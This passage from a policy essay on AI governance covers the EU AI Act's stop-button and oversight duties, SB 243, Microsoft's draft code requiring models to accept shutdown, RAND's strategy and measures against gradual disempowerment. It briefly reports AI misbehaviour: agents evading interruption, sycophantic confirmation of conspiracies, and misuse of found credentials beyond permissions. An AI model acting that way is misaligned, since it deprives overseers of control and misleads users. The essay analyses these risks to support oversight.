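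Narayanan and Kapoor warn that labelling a whole field high-risk may be a mistake, because the same field can include both automated decisions about people and software that reads scanned forms. The Act partly allows for this by exempting many systems that only do a narrow procedural task. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a law shouldn't treat every system without constant human approval as unsupervised. Such a law would discourage companies from developing better ways to supervise AI.

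The rules for high-risk systems support human agency by requiring suppliers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. The housing clerk's assistant would therefore have to be designed to inform her judgement rather than replace it.

The second set of rules covers general-purpose models, which have too many uses to list. All their developers must provide technical documentation and a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for openly released models. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities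 or reach. This makes the rule more flexible than a fixed threshold, but officials must first notice that a model trained with less computation is dangerous.

| Part of the AI Act | Timetable |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | Since February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| The Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose rules | Since August 2026 |
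| Duties for high-risk uses | Originally August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed waiting until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |

On the Commission's proposed timetable, the rules that most directly protect people's judgement come last.

They also leave a lot unsettled. The Act requires a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez notes that it doesn't specify who may press it, on what evidence, or who is responsible if nobody presses it. He examined forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart.

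Perez compares the AI button to the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press and everyone understands. In February 2026, a man's clothing got caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station. People walked past him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. An AI agent is much harder to stop, because it may be running in several places or trying to avoid interruption. Perez wants a duty to maintain a working stop control at every point where someone could halt an agent, emergency powers over the computers it runs on, and fallbacks that don't need AI. Without such a fallback, the clerk might reasonably hesitate to press the button.

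### Protecting people who confide in chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not ordinary customer service bots. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must make clear that it isn't. The company must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to crisis services. When it knows a user is a child, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

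The law puts the use-dependent view into practice. It has no compute threshold, and a person can break it with an old, weak model as easily as with a new one. It also lets an injured person seek a remedy without waiting for a regulator to act.

But it addresses only some of the harm that Sharma and colleagues found. The users who believed in conspiracies could accept Claude's "CONFIRMED" while knowing that it was an AI, and a reminder to take a break wouldn't have corrected that answer. A rule against excessive agreement would address more of the harm, but it would be hard to write. The American woman whose chatbot encouraged her to leave her partner might object to a law that made chatbots refuse to take sides.

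### A code for the model itself

Microsoft has drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which is meant to guide its models' behaviour from 2027 and keep them under human control. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft published it in September and opened a public consultation with *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules.

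An assistant in the housing office might be told to send forty letters by five o'clock, then find that it has no permission to open ten of the files. Under the code, it should send the other thirty letters and report the problem, even if it has found a password that would open the remaining files. This rule directly addresses incidents like the summer's break-ins with exposed credentials.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well its models will follow it. Written principles also don't settle the dispute about thresholds, which is partly about whether a model's trained habits will last as it becomes more capable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seems to want protection in case those habits don't last. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026) reports his view that companies should treat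 an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or become compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

The gradual view raises a different problem. An assistant that obeyed the council perfectly would satisfy a code about human control, but the tenants would lose the clerk who might have refused to evict them. A code for models mostly deals with whether a human is in control, rather than whether the people affected are.

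### Keeping options open

RAND, an American research organisation, published a national strategy in 2026 that tries to avoid betting on any one view. It is called "Freedom of Action", and its aims are to secure American geopolitical advantage and to bring humanity through the arrival of superintelligence alive and "with agency". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

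RAND identifies five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. The best strategy varies greatly with the answers. If restraint is feasible, countries might agree to a verifiable halt. If coexistence is feasible but no country can gain a decisive lead, the United States might develop superintelligence jointly with China. RAND also considers hardened, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails.

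Freedom of Action proposes funding preparations that keep these strategies available. To preserve human agency, it recommends investing in AI safety, building tools for that purpose, sharing AI's benefits and preparing society for disruption. It also recommends improving public understanding of AI and writing emergency plans. For security, it proposes developing ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements, and training officials who could regulate the technology.

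*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two sides belong together because people need an "ecosystem" in which they keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and nobody can build one unless rival countries stay reasonably stable. Other RAND work develops parts of the plan. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing to avoid disaster at whatever speed advanced AI arrives, rather than racing towards it or slowing it down. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 policy games in which participants dealt with severe economic disruption and worked out what they would have needed beforehand.

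Preparing for several futures is sensible when nobody knows which is coming, but some options expire. If training costs keep falling, a government that holds a moratorium in reserve for five years may no longer be able to enforce one. Preparing also costs money that a government racing for advantage might prefer to spend on the race. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles RAND's "acceleration" strategy, which he likens to putting all resources into a faster engine and none into seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

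Britain hopes countries will first agree on a few principles. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

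The G20 is a reasonable place to seek international agreement because it includes both the United States and China. But two governments could both endorse "human control" while meaning quite different things by it, as could Aguirre and Narayanan. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so slow negotiations could delay the law too.

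### Counting who can decide

Limits on AI capability don't prevent an organisation from replacing its staff with existing AI. Product rules check one system at a time, so a thousand assistants could each pass and together leave a ministry with hardly anyone able to object to an order. To deal with gradual disempowerment, governments would also need to know how much say people still have and protect it.

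In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this erosion using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, and minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

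Suppose a committee of five councillors decides by majority vote what the hardship rule means. Any three can form a majority, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The last three rows show three ways AI could reduce the councillors' power.

| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Those made up only of people |
|---|---|---|
| Five councillors | 10 groups of three | 10 |
| Three councillors, after AI replaces the work of two | 3 groups of two | 3 |
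| Three councillors and two AI systems with votes | 10 groups of three | 1 |
| Five councillors, choosing from a shortlist that AI has drawn up | 10 groups of three | 10 |

In the third row, people can still decide without the AI systems, but only if all three agree. The last row looks as good as the first, although the AI may have left out the reading that most councillors would have preferred. Moon and Boudreaux call this danger agenda control. Anyone using the measure therefore has to look at how options reach the committee as well as who votes on them.

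At the model's formal end point, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system, a ruler with an obedient AI system, or all the members of a committee that requires unanimity. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore useful only alongside a list of who is in them.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to track the make-up of decisive coalitions over the years, because no single change may look alarming. Organisations should also test whether they could return decisions to people. The housing office could run such a test by switching off its assistant for a week each year. It would lose some output but find out whether the clerks still knew the regulations.

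Economies are harder to measure because no single body decides what share of income goes to wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring people's share of economic activity and influence. To protect that share, they propose that governments limit AI systems' ownership of assets, tax AI revenue to support people, and make democratic decisions faster and more representative. AI could also help by faithfully representing people who lack the time or expertise to argue their own case.

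Taxing AI companies would do more to protect people's incomes than their influence. Broad ownership of those companies might protect influence better, if the shares carried votes that people could use in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour redistribution, and would tax AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They warn governments against adopting AI carelessly, as New York City did with a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But if governments adopt AI too slowly, people may turn to less accountable private chatbots for advice on taxes and benefits.

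Companies and countries that adopt any of these protections to keep people in charge may fall behind rivals that don't. So measures against gradual disempowerment could need international agreement, as Amodei's plan for slowing the frontier does.

### If there is a threshold after all

Most of these measures would still make sense if catastrophe became a real risk only above some level of capability. Incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent testing could help people notice when AI was nearing that level. The emergency powers Perez proposes would give someone authority to act on the warning, and RAND's work on verification could make an international halt possible. Keeping skilled people involved in important decisions would also help, because someone would need to understand what had gone wrong and run things while the AI was off.

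Resilience would also be worth building, because dangerous abilities probably won't all arrive at once and better defences would reduce the harm from the earlier ones. RAND itself favours defences and buying time if danger is close. Microsoft's code would be worth adopting, but not as the only protection. The law on companion chatbots would still help the people it protects, though it would make almost no difference to the risk of catastrophe. None of these measures would prevent a company from building a system nobody could control, so someone who held the threshold view would want them in addition to limits on capability.

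That person would reject the fourth group of resilience measures, at least for models near the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government could later merge its regulators or end a subsidy for competition. But it couldn't recall a powerful model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so the decision to release one openly has to be right the first time.
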